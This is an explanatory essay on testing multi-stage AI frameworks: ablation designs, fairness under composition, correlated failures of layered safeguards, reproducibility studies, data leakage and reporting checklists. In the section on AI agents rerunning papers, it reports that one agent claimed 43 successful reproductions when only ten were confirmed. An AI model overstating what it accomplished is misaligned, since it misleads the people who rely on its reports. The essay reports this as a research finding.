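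Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where *s* is the number of components in *S*, and the sum covers every set that doesn't contain *i*. Five components have 120 possible orders but only 32 combinations, so the calculation needs the same 32 runs as a full factorial. Ten components would need 1,024 runs, and researchers usually estimate the shares from a random sample of orders instead.

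With five components, a weighted average over all combinations gives one-fifth of the weight to the effect of adding a component to the bare model and one-fifth to the effect of adding it to the other four. The remaining three-fifths goes to combinations in between, many of which nobody would use. An agency deciding whether to drop the filter needs to know how the full framework performs without it, and the average doesn't isolate that effect.

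Shapley values can also hide interactions. Two components that work independently and add 0.07 and 0.06 would have the same Shapley values as fine-tuning and the filter. Dropping the filter would lower the score by 0.06 in that case, but it lowers the score by only 0.01 here. If fine-tuning is expensive, the agency might reasonably choose the filter alone, which scores 0.82, after checking that the filter doesn't reach that score by blocking useful drafts.

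| Design | Runs for five components | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one at a time | 6 | The loss when each component leaves the full framework | Components that cover for each other |
| Add one at a time | 6 | The gain from each component alone | Components that only work together |
| Full factorial | 32 | Main effects and all interactions | Effects of settings between "on" and "off" |
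| Half fraction | 16 | Main effects and interactions between pairs | Interactions among three or more components |
| Shapley values | 32 | Each component's share of the total gain | Whether components overlap or depend on each other |

The second team's results also weaken the claim that reweighting drives the gain. The assistant scored 0.71 with the audit, reweighting and human review, but without fine-tuning or the filter. If the paper's baseline of 0.71 was the model with none of the stages, those three together added nothing on their own. Reweighting might still help when fine-tuning is present, or it might raise the score while another stage lowers it. The team would have to switch off reweighting to find out.

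### An ablation of a value-alignment framework

*Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026) shows how much an ablation can reveal and how the ablation's design limits the conclusions. The paper presents MCF-CVA, a framework for producing answers that reflect several moral values. The researchers fine-tuned five copies of a language model, one each for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Another model splits the five answers into short moral claims. A fusion step ranks pairs of claims by combining scores for the five values, and repeats this for up to six layers. The framework then rewrites the best pair as an answer.

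Wu and colleagues measured how closely each answer matched a human-revised one, using an automatic measure called BERTScore. The best of the five models scored 0.8663 by itself. These are the results for the framework and its reduced versions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full framework | 0.9098 |
| Only one layer of fusion | 0.9007 |
| No final rewriting | 0.9075 |
| A random pair of claims in place of fusion | 0.8827 |
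| No splitting into claims and no fusion | 0.8621 |

The final rewriting adds only 0.0023, so most of the gain did not come from having another model polish the text. Fusion adds 0.0271 over a random choice. About two-thirds of that comes from the first layer and the remaining 0.0091 from the extra layers.

But random choice is a weak baseline. Comparison with a simpler rule, such as picking the pair with the highest average score across the five values, would have better tested whether the framework needs such an elaborate procedure.

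The last row changes two components at once because fusion can't run without separate claims. Comparing it with the row above gives an effect of 0.0206 for splitting, but only when the framework picks claims at random. No version has fusion without splitting, so nobody can calculate an interaction between them. Many frameworks have stages that depend on each other like this, and treating such stages as one component is more accurate.

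Splitting answers into claims may have helped partly by making the answers shorter. Using two pairs of claims reduced the score to 0.8936, and Wu and colleagues suggest this was because the human answers were short. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that BERTScore doesn't capture every aspect of value alignment and that human evaluation is essential.

The extra layers didn't help on a second task, judging whether an action was clearly wrong. The best combination's accuracy fell from 93.31% in the first layer to 92.43% in the second and 92.20% in the third, where the process stopped. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the final result beat an earlier study's 90.40%, but the first layer alone beat it by more. Each figure is the best of many combinations, so selection may explain some of the difference. Even so, a component that helps on one task may be useless or harmful on another.

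### Why good parts can make a bad whole

A framework can fail even if each component passes its own test. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved this in *Fairness Under Composition* for a definition of fairness that requires people who are similar for the purposes of a task to have similar chances of each outcome.

In one of their examples, an advertiser for jobs and an advertiser for household goods compete for a single space on a web page. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the jobs advertiser bids 80% of the time for each of two equally qualified people. The household advertiser always wins when it bids, and it bids 50% of the time for the first person and 10% of the time for the second, because they differ in how much they want household goods. The first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Both advertisers behaved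 fairly by the standards of their own task, but equally qualified people had very different chances of seeing the job.

Dwork and Ilvento also offer a remedy, in which the website picks an advertiser at random and lets only that one decide whether to bid. If it picks each advertiser half the time, both people see the job advertisement with probability 0.40. The drawback is that the website shows fewer advertisements.

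Correcting the combined system using a crude metric can create a new problem. If household advertisers bid heavily for new mothers, women as a group will see fewer job advertisements. The jobs advertiser might respond by bidding more for women until the overall rates for men and women match. Most of the extra advertisements would go to women without children, so mothers would still be at a disadvantage, and a test that compared only men and women would not detect it.

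Repeating a fair check can make it unfair by some definitions. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of passing. In the other group, half the people always pass and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. If people who fail get a second attempt, the pass rates become 93.75% and 87.5%. This could happen in a framework that redrafts a decision until the filter accepts it. Dwork and Ilvento regard this example as partly a technicality, since the second attempt brings the individuals' chances closer together.

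Proofs establish that components that are fair on their own can form an unfair system, but not that this is common. Careful design can also build a fair system from parts that look unfair. Testing components separately therefore can't settle whether the whole system is fair.

Defences against different risks can also interact. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed cases in which a defence against one risk changed a model's exposure to another. For example, adversarial training makes a model harder to fool with altered inputs, but can also make it easier to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. They suggest that many of these effects occur because defences change how much a model memorises.

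*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) measured such side effects by comparing 32 defended language models with their undefended versions on safety, fairness and privacy. In 166 comparisons on risks the defence did not target, risk rose significantly in 83, fell significantly in 45, and showed no clear change in 38. If no defence had any side effects, about eight comparisons would have been significant by chance.

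Whether a defence made other risks better or worse depended on its purpose. In the 18 models to which Meng and colleagues applied defences themselves, fairness defences made other risks worse in 22 comparisons and better in eight, while safety defences made them worse in nine and better in 17. The same method could also have opposite effects on different models. A form of preference fine-tuning made one small Llama model's privacy judgements 28.3% worse on the study's measure, but improved those of two other models.

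One safety defence did not change how a Mistral model responded to direct requests for private information. But when Meng and colleagues tried to extract email addresses from the model's training data, the rate of leaks was 60.1% higher than before the defence was applied. A framework paper that tested privacy only with direct requests would have missed this side effect.

Ordinary training may explain part of the damage. Meng and colleagues checked four cases by training the same models on harmless maths problems instead. The risk fell in two cases, and in the other two it rose by less than it had with the defence. Their statistical tests cover chance variation in the models' answers but not in training. The models were also fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters. The study left out output filters, so its results apply more directly to the invented framework's training stages.

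These studies examine how one defence affects other risks. *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing such side effects, distinguishes them from conflicts that appear only when developers combine several defences. A framework can have both problems, and a factorial experiment can detect them if researchers report each risk separately rather than combining the risks into one score.

### Safeguards that fail together

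Many frameworks rely on layers of protection, in the hope that one layer will catch what another misses. Suppose the output filter and the caseworker each miss 10% of harmful drafts. If their misses are independent, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of harmful drafts get past both. But if the caseworker misses half of the drafts that the filter missed, 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% get past both.

The caseworker still misses only 10% overall in the second case, so testing the filter and the caseworker separately would give the same results in both cases. With those miss rates, anywhere from 0% to 10% of the harmful drafts could get through.

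Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program independently, run all the versions and accept the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment.

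Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

Students from different universities still shared failures. Some made the same subtle errors in geometry, such as forgetting one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem might be harder for everyone. They cautioned that their result covered one small program and didn't prove that voting never works. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

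In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. At least two failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with an expected 115. Many programs calculated the circle passing through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' models.

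Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the individual failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting that one program. Voting was much less useful against the shared mistake, because two of the three programs often made it.

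*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks, with 12 models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model.

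They also give a simple check for any two safeguards. If one fails on *F*₁ of *T* cases and the other on *F*₂, the expected number of shared failures under independence is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. For example, if the filter and the caseworker each miss ten of 100 harmful drafts, we would expect 10 × 10/100 = 1 shared miss. Five would be a warning that they tend to miss the same drafts. Some drafts are harder for every safeguard, so it is best to make this comparison separately for easy and hard cases.

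Language models also make similar mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

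A model can be a poor judge of another model's work when the two make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. This problem may be severe in a framework whose filter and drafting model come from the same family.

More recent results suggest that adding models is an unreliable solution. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors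 of three older models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

None of these studies measured how often caseworkers miss harmful drafts that a filter has also missed. People may make different mistakes from models, which is a good reason to include them, but a fluent draft with a plausible error might fool both. The invented paper could measure this by giving caseworkers a set of harmful drafts that the filter had passed. The set would need to be large, because if caseworkers missed five out of ten, the 95% interval for their miss rate would run from roughly 24% to 76%.

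### Stages that are hard to switch off

All of these designs assume that researchers can turn off a component without changing anything else. Retraining the model on the original records doesn't fully undo a data audit if the developers used the audit's findings to write the filter's rules. To avoid this, a second team that never saw the audit could build the comparison system, or the authors could freeze the settings of the other stages before the audit begins.

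It would be unethical for an agency to send claimants unreviewed decisions just to test the effect of human review. Instead, it can save each draft before and after review and have independent experts assess both versions, counting the drafts that reviewers corrected separately from those they made worse.

A before-and-after comparison can miss changes in behaviour. Caseworkers who know that a filter has already checked a draft may read it less carefully, and developers who expect a human check may tolerate more errors. To test the first possibility, researchers could add drafts with known errors to the queue and tell caseworkers about the filter in a randomly chosen half of the sessions. The researchers would need to intercept these drafts before anyone acted on them.

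Researchers can also vary the amount of review instead of removing it. They might randomly assign drafts to two or ten minutes of review, or to one or two caseworkers. If the extra time makes no difference, the agency can save money, but it can't conclude that two minutes of review is worthless.

Governance steps, such as a meeting to approve a release, are even harder to test. They happen rarely, they affect a whole team, and their main effect may be to make people prepare more carefully. A team can partly work around this by saving the version of the system it planned to release going into the meeting and scoring it alongside the version it released afterwards. The difference in scores measures the effect of changes caused by the meeting, but not the effect of the preparation. If the two versions are consistently identical, any benefit must come from the preparation or from releases that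 the meeting stopped.

Researchers can also replace the step with a weaker form. For example, a committee could have the power to block releases by some teams but only advise others. With enough teams, researchers could assign the two forms at random, as they do in medical trials of multi-part interventions. A single company will rarely have enough teams for this, but it can log what each step changed, who asked for the change and whether later tests supported it. The log can reveal steps that never change anything, but it can't show what the team would have done without a given step.

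Sometimes no substitute is practical, particularly when several governance steps share the same staff and meetings. The authors should then treat those steps as one component and claim benefits only for the group as a whole.

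## Rerunning the work

The second team in the invented example could switch stages on and off because it had working copies of all five. Most readers of a framework paper have only the paper and whatever its authors released with it.

### What an outsider needs

| Material | In the invented example | What an outsider can't do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code for every stage | Scripts for the audit, reweighting, fine-tuning, filter and scoring | Run the same steps in the same order |
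| Prompts | Full instructions for the drafting model and for any model that judges drafts | Get comparable drafts and scores |
| Model versions | The exact version of each model, or the trained model itself | Tell a change in the model from an error in the paper |
| Data splits | Lists of the cases used for training, tuning and testing | Check that no test case reached the training data |
| Thresholds | The filter's cut-off and the definition of an under-represented group | Block the same drafts and reweight the same cases |
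| Rater instructions | What raters read before choosing between drafts | Collect equivalent preferences |
| Computing budget | Hardware, running time, training runs and attempts per draft | Plan the rerun, or give a baseline equal resources |
| Rules for human intervention | When caseworkers may edit or reject a draft, and how long they have | Repeat the human review |

The stages run in sequence, so a gap in the released materials for one stage affects every stage after it. Suppose the authors release everything except the rater instructions. An outsider has to guess what the raters were supposed to reward, and fine-tuning produces a different model. The authors chose the filter's threshold for the original model's drafts, so it may now block too many or too few. Caseworkers then review different drafts. If the final score is 0.78, nobody can tell whether the framework is worse than reported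 or the guess was bad.

Longer pipelines are also more likely to be missing something. If authors release each stage in full 90% of the time, independently of the other stages, they will release a complete five-stage pipeline 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Authors can make a partial rerun possible by publishing what each stage produced: the corrected records, the raters' choices, the trained model, and the 500 drafts before and after review. An outsider who cannot rerun one stage can then start from its output. This matters most for human review, because caseworkers would not make exactly the same edits twice. With the saved drafts, an outsider can at least repeat the scoring.

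Even careful authors can't ensure that others will be able to repeat an experiment on a hosted model. A company runs a hosted model on its own computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. The company can change the model without renaming it, or withdraw it. After that, nobody outside the company can repeat the original experiment, and the best available test is a replication with another model. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, warned that results from models with secret code and training data might be almost impossible to reproduce independently.

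Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an attempt to rerun leading papers from ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference. Some relied on public models that had already gone offline. Authors who use a hosted model should save all its outputs and repeat the main comparison with a model that anyone can download and keep.

### How often people succeed

Gundersen and colleagues selected 30 highly cited AI papers, ten each from 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. The team spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. It reproduced at least some results from six of the seven papers with shared code and data (86%) and from five of the 15 with only shared data (33%). For those 15, the team had to write its own code, so the attempts were closer to replications.

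With so few papers, these rates are very uncertain. Their 95% intervals are about 49% to 97% and 15% to 58%. The standard for success was also low, since one experiment with an agreeing result could be enough. The six successes include a paper for which the team completed one of ten experiments. The team completed every experiment for only three of the 22 papers.

Untidy or incomplete code did not seem to matter much, as long as people could read what was there. Poor descriptions of data were more damaging. In five cases the dataset described in the paper didn't match the version online, and all five attempts to rerun the work failed. This suggests that the invented paper should record with particular care which cases the audit changed.

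Authors now share much more. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among papers reporting experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%, but they reran nothing. They applied Gundersen and colleagues' two success rates to the amount of sharing in each year. In 2024, 64% of papers shared both and 27% used open data without sharing code, which gives

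0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64.

The estimate therefore depends on attempts to rerun 22 much older papers, and Coakley and colleagues call it highly uncertain. They also counted code as open if a paper mentioned a link to it, without checking what was there.

Released code may be incomplete. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI agent to compare 100 papers with their code. The code was retrievable for 87 papers, but the agent found the code behind every result it traced for only eight. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged 1.7% incorrect and 8.3% trivial. Most of the reported problems therefore seem real, though the agent may sometimes have missed code that existed.

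### How well AI agents do in 2026

AI agents can now attempt far more reruns than people have time for. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they set one result to reproduce, how close the agent had to get, and a computing budget. They chose the least compute-intensive experiment that still supported the paper's main claim.

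| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The difference between the first two rows may be due to chance. The drop to the last row is clearer and fits Gundersen and colleagues' finding that shared code helps.

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost. Stronger agents would probably do better. More computing time might not help much, since failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their budget. A common mistake was writing the method from scratch without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

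An agent's own report of success is unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 reproductions, but a separate model that inspected the logs and outputs confirmed only ten of its runs. In 76 of the 400 attempts, an agent carried out the experiment faithfully but missed the target, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, chance or the original paper was responsible.

Salunkhe and colleagues also excluded papers that needed a paid or closed service, which ruled out many papers built on hosted models. They didn't test any pipelines that involved caseworkers. The same agents would therefore probably have lower success rates on typical framework papers.

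The strongest models still struggle in other fields. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains 93 tasks, mostly from physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. Agents had to recreate an experiment in specialist software, and the testers then reran each agent's work from scratch. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, earned more than 90% of the marks on 13 tasks, and no agent did so on 71. The agents were better at building and running simulations than at producing results that supported the original paper's claim, so a run that finishes without errors is poor evidence of a successful reproduction.

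Training agents to replicate research seems to make them better at it. Hughes (2026) reports in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that Faraday, a fairly small model trained on replication tasks, outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on tasks it had not seen. Both models now have stronger successors.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* describes a challenge in which people used coding agents to test the main claims of the conference's papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so a single agent's verdict should not settle a dispute.

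The other effort, by a group called SAI that a University of Chicago computer scientist co-founded, examined the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks and completed 105 reruns. Huxiu reports that only eight of these reruns confirmed more than 80% of the paper's claims. A full rerun cost a median of about $8,900, and 17 papers cost more than $100,000 each. Salunkhe and colleagues spent about $12 per attempt because they tested only one inexpensive result from each paper.

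A reproduction success rate means little unless readers know how much of each paper had to be reproduced. For a framework paper, agents should have to reproduce at least the main comparison and every ablation that supports a claim about a component. If a paper reports 0.84 for its framework and 0.71 for the baseline, an agent that reproduces only the 0.84 has not reproduced the gain.

### The reproducibility track at NeurIPS

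Researchers have had little incentive to rerun other people's work because conferences mainly reward new methods. In 2026, NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for such studies, an official track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment. The track welcomes successful reproductions, partial replications and failed attempts, along with studies that test whether a claim holds more widely. It also accepts work on the reproducibility of AI agents and on automated tools for rerunning papers.

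Authors must first get their study accepted by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews it in full. The committee then mainly checks that the study fits the track's scope. Accepted authors present at the conference in Sydney in December 2026, but their papers do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. NeurIPS strongly recommends that they share their own code but doesn't require it.

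The track covers claims published since 2025 in top machine learning conferences and journals, so someone who reran a framework from a medical or public policy journal might have to publish elsewhere. But a failed rerun of an eligible paper now has a respectable outlet, which should reduce the temptation to publish only successes.

### When authors can't publish everything

In the invented paper, the researchers could not put claimants' records online. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who would require authors to list their safety claims in a claim inventory, propose three tiers of disclosure for such cases.

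| Tier | Who sees the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Whatever the evidence would normally support |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary | A strong claim with stated qualifications |
| Restricted | Nobody outside, with a public explanation of why | Background information only |

Public disclosure is the default. Authors may use the controlled tier if publication would create a serious risk, such as to security or privacy. They may use the restricted tier only if confidential review is also impossible. A restricted result can't justify releasing a system or show that a risk is below a threshold.

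In the invented example, the authors could publish the code, prompts and thresholds and let a panel inspect the records. If the agency refused the panel access, the authors could still mention the 0.84 but could not use it to argue that benefits offices should adopt the assistant.

As evidence that voluntary disclosure falls short, Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on disclosure. They report an average score of 40 out of 100, with six major developers at zero for information about their models. They add that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with test data. The Index grades companies, not papers, so its scores don't measure how many of their results outsiders could reproduce. The missing information about overlap is more relevant, because without it nobody can check whether a hosted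 model was trained on a benchmark's answers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues would require publication only for the public tier, which is their answer to the possible objection that publishing some safety tests would help attackers. They point out that medical ethics boards already examine private patient data in confidence, and they would ban local copies and log every access. Their case that sensitive work can have outside scrutiny is convincing, though no set of rules can rule out a leak.

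Withholding code may also do less to prevent misuse than it used to. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether agents can recreate closed biological tools from limited public information. If they can, authors might have to withhold parts of the paper's description too.

The reply on resources is weaker. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a trial with five papers would take 200 to 300 reviewer hours, or 40 to 60 hours per paper split among five to seven people. They assume that partner institutions would provide the secure computers. A large conference could probably meet these demands, but each reviewer would have only about six to 12 hours per paper, and Gundersen and colleagues often failed to finish in 40 hours. The panel could read the prompts and recalculate some scores, but it could not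 retrain a five-stage framework. The label "confidentially reviewed" would therefore mean that experts had inspected the evidence without reproducing the result.

Reviewer capacity is the hardest problem, because few people both understand these tests and are independent of the companies that run them. Vishwarupe and colleagues would start with at most five papers per conference, send cases to specialist institutes, and use a single reviewer for less dangerous material. That is realistic for a trial, but the controlled tier would remain small for years. Conferences could start by asking authors to state a tier and weaken claims that nobody can check, since this needs no panel.

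### Leakage

Access to the materials matters partly because they can reveal that test data leaked into a system's development. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered 22 papers that documented leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies. The project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, lists 648 affected studies in 30 fields in its latest table, from May 2024.

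Neither number gives the rate of leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported errors. The total grew as they found more such papers, and one review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648 studies. The list covers scientific papers that use machine learning as a tool, so it also can't show how common leakage is in framework papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage in three groups. In the first group, developers fail to keep training and test data separate. In the second, the model uses information it should not have, such as a patient's blood-pressure drugs when predicting high blood pressure. In the third, the test cases differ from those the claim is about. For example, a claim about new patients may be tested on data from patients who are also in the training data.

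One type from the first group, preparing the data before splitting it, could easily occur in the invented framework:

1. The data audit finds only 200 past cases from people with irregular wages.
2. To give these cases more weight, the developers copy them until each appears five times, making 1,000 records out of a total of 5,000.
3. The developers then choose 500 of the 5,000 records at random as test cases. About 100 of these will be copied cases. For each one, the chance that at least one of its four other copies is in the training data is about 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%.
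4. During preference fine-tuning, raters choose the best draft for a training copy, and the model learns to write that draft.
5. In the test, the model receives the same case again and repeats the approved draft.

If the assistant scores 1.00 on the 100 copied cases and 0.80 on the other 400, its average is 0.84, but it might score 0.80 or less on new cases. A baseline without fine-tuning never learned from the copies, so the leak also inflates the assistant's gain over the baseline. Worse, the assistant would look best for people with irregular wages, even if it served new claimants from that group badly. The developers could have avoided this by setting aside the test cases before making any copies, then copying only the training cases.

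Kapoor and Narayanan also showed that leakage can account for all the apparent progress in a line of research. They searched for papers on predicting civil wars and found 12 that tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex machine learning models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage, and Kapoor and Narayanan found no errors in the other eight. In one of the four, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together.

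After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to Princeton University's page, nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers alone. The corrections were possible because the original researchers had shared their code.

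### What a matching number proves

Suppose an outside team reruns the invented framework and gets 0.84 for it and 0.71 for the baseline. The team has shown that the released materials work and that the authors reported their numbers accurately. If the team also retrained the model, it has some evidence that the result didn't depend on one lucky training run.

Even when the rerun matches the original score, the score can still be invalid and the baseline weak. The average still obscures the fall in helpfulness, and the plain model with an equal budget still scores 0.81. If copied cases leaked into the test, rerunning the original code will include them again and return the same 0.84.

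When a rerun doesn't match the published results, the cause is hard to identify. The authors or the team rerunning the work may have made a mistake, or the company behind a hosted model may have changed it. The team should first run the authors' code on the authors' saved outputs, which separates scoring errors from changes in the model.

Once the numbers match, the team will learn more from a replication than from another rerun. The team could compare the framework with the equal-budget plain model on cases from another benefits office, keeping those cases away from anyone developing either system. If the framework still does better, the claim has passed a test that the original data could not provide.

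## What reporting checklists catch and miss

Nobody can replicate a framework if the paper leaves out a prompt, a threshold or the rules for human review. Journals and conferences try to prevent such gaps with reporting checklists, which are questions that authors answer about their own papers. Readers can use a good answer to find the error bars or the data splits, but not to judge whether the baseline was fair or the framework works.

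### What the checklists ask

NeurIPS made every author complete a checklist in 2019, and *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. NeurIPS (2021) says its 2021 checklist reused some of the earlier wording. The current version, printed in NeurIPS's 2026 paper template, has 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each and justify each answer in one or two sentences. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist, and it publishes the final answers with accepted papers.

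| What a reader of a framework paper needs | 2019 checklist | 2026 checklist |
|---|---|---|
| A named baseline | No question | Only in the advice on code, which should reproduce the baselines as well as the new method |
| Component ablations | No question | No question |
| A defined score | Yes | No separate question |
| Uncertainty | Yes, with defined error bars | Yes, with the kind of variation that the error bars capture |
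| A pipeline that others can rerun | Asks about code | Asks about code, data, exact commands and computing resources, but accepts "no" |

NeurIPS has dropped the 2019 question about how authors define their measure. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, a later version of the 2019 list, kept that question and also has an item on the exact number of training and evaluation runs. NeurIPS now has no separate question about the number of runs either.

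One item in the 2026 checklist could expose unequal tuning. Authors should disclose whether the whole project, including preliminary and failed runs, used more computation than the reported experiments. If the invented paper's authors had tuned the framework far more than the baseline, readers could at least suspect it from an honest answer.

The gaps matter beyond one conference. ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for research on language processing, draws largely on NeurIPS's 2021 version. Other checklists serve narrower groups:

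- REFORMS is for scientists who use machine learning as a research tool. Kapoor and Narayanan, who catalogued leakage across the sciences, led the group that wrote it. It includes questions about leakage and about whether the baselines are appropriate.
- TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or test language models in health care, and covers details such as the model's version and the prompts.
- CONSORT-AI adds questions about AI to CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised medical trials. These trials have a control group, so a baseline is part of the design.
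- STREAM is for developers' reports on whether their models have dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It includes questions about how people performed on the same test.
- The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is for people who build tests for AI agents. One of its concerns is whether an agent that does nothing could still score points.

These five checklists are binding only if a journal, funder or company adopts them. None was written for a framework that drafts benefits decisions, though its authors could use the REFORMS questions or the seven-item checklist that comes with PACE, the method for matching computing budgets.

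### Whether checklists change papers

The best evidence comes from animal research, where the ARRIVE guidelines list what authors should report. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2015 into two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete an ARRIVE checklist, giving the page where they had addressed each item, and handled the other group as usual. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the trial. Trained assessors scored the 672 accepted manuscripts without knowing which group each came from.

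No manuscript in either group followed the guidelines fully. The median manuscript met 36.8% of the relevant items without the request and 39.5% with it. Only one of the 38 items clearly improved, the description of how the animals were kept, which was adequate in 52.1% of manuscripts without the request and 74.1% with it. The request also increased the median time before a manuscript reached an academic editor from 9 days to 13.

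Random assignment makes it unlikely that more careful authors ended up in one group. However, the trial tested asking authors to complete a checklist, not strictly enforcing it. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. If authors ignored two requests, the journal processed their manuscript anyway, and 31 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the checklist group had no checklist.

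The trial could also have missed modest gains, because Hair and colleagues planned it to detect large ones, such as an item rising from 30% to 50% of manuscripts. One item covered both randomisation and blinding, and few manuscripts satisfied both parts. When Hair and colleagues separated them, the share of manuscripts that reported whether animals were assigned at random was 29.1% without the request and 41.5% with it, while reporting of blinding barely changed. They had not planned this comparison and ran no statistical test on it, so it is only tentative evidence that a question covering several things can hide progress on one of them. Any checklist that treats a five-stage framework as a single item could have the same problem.

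Studies of the *Nature* journals are more encouraging but have weaker designs. From May 2013, these journals required life-science authors to complete a checklist while revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared 223 articles from before the change with 225 from after, and with similar articles in other journals. Hair and colleagues summarise the findings on this change as a significant improvement over the comparison journals.

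*A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell*, which had no such checklist. Across 80 animal studies from 2013 and 2015, reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample-size calculations improved at least three times as much at *Nature*. The comparison helps to rule out a general trend, which would probably have affected both journals, but it can't rule out the effect of other changes at *Nature*. According to *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric*, *Nature* made a significant push on rigour with its authors in 2013 and 2014, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as the checklist did.

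*Nature* seems to have had more success than *PLOS ONE*, perhaps because an author revising a paper for *Nature* has a strong reason to do what the editors ask. Hair and colleagues also point to earlier reports that reporting improves when someone assesses compliance during peer review. No study here compares checked and unchecked checklists at the same journal, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

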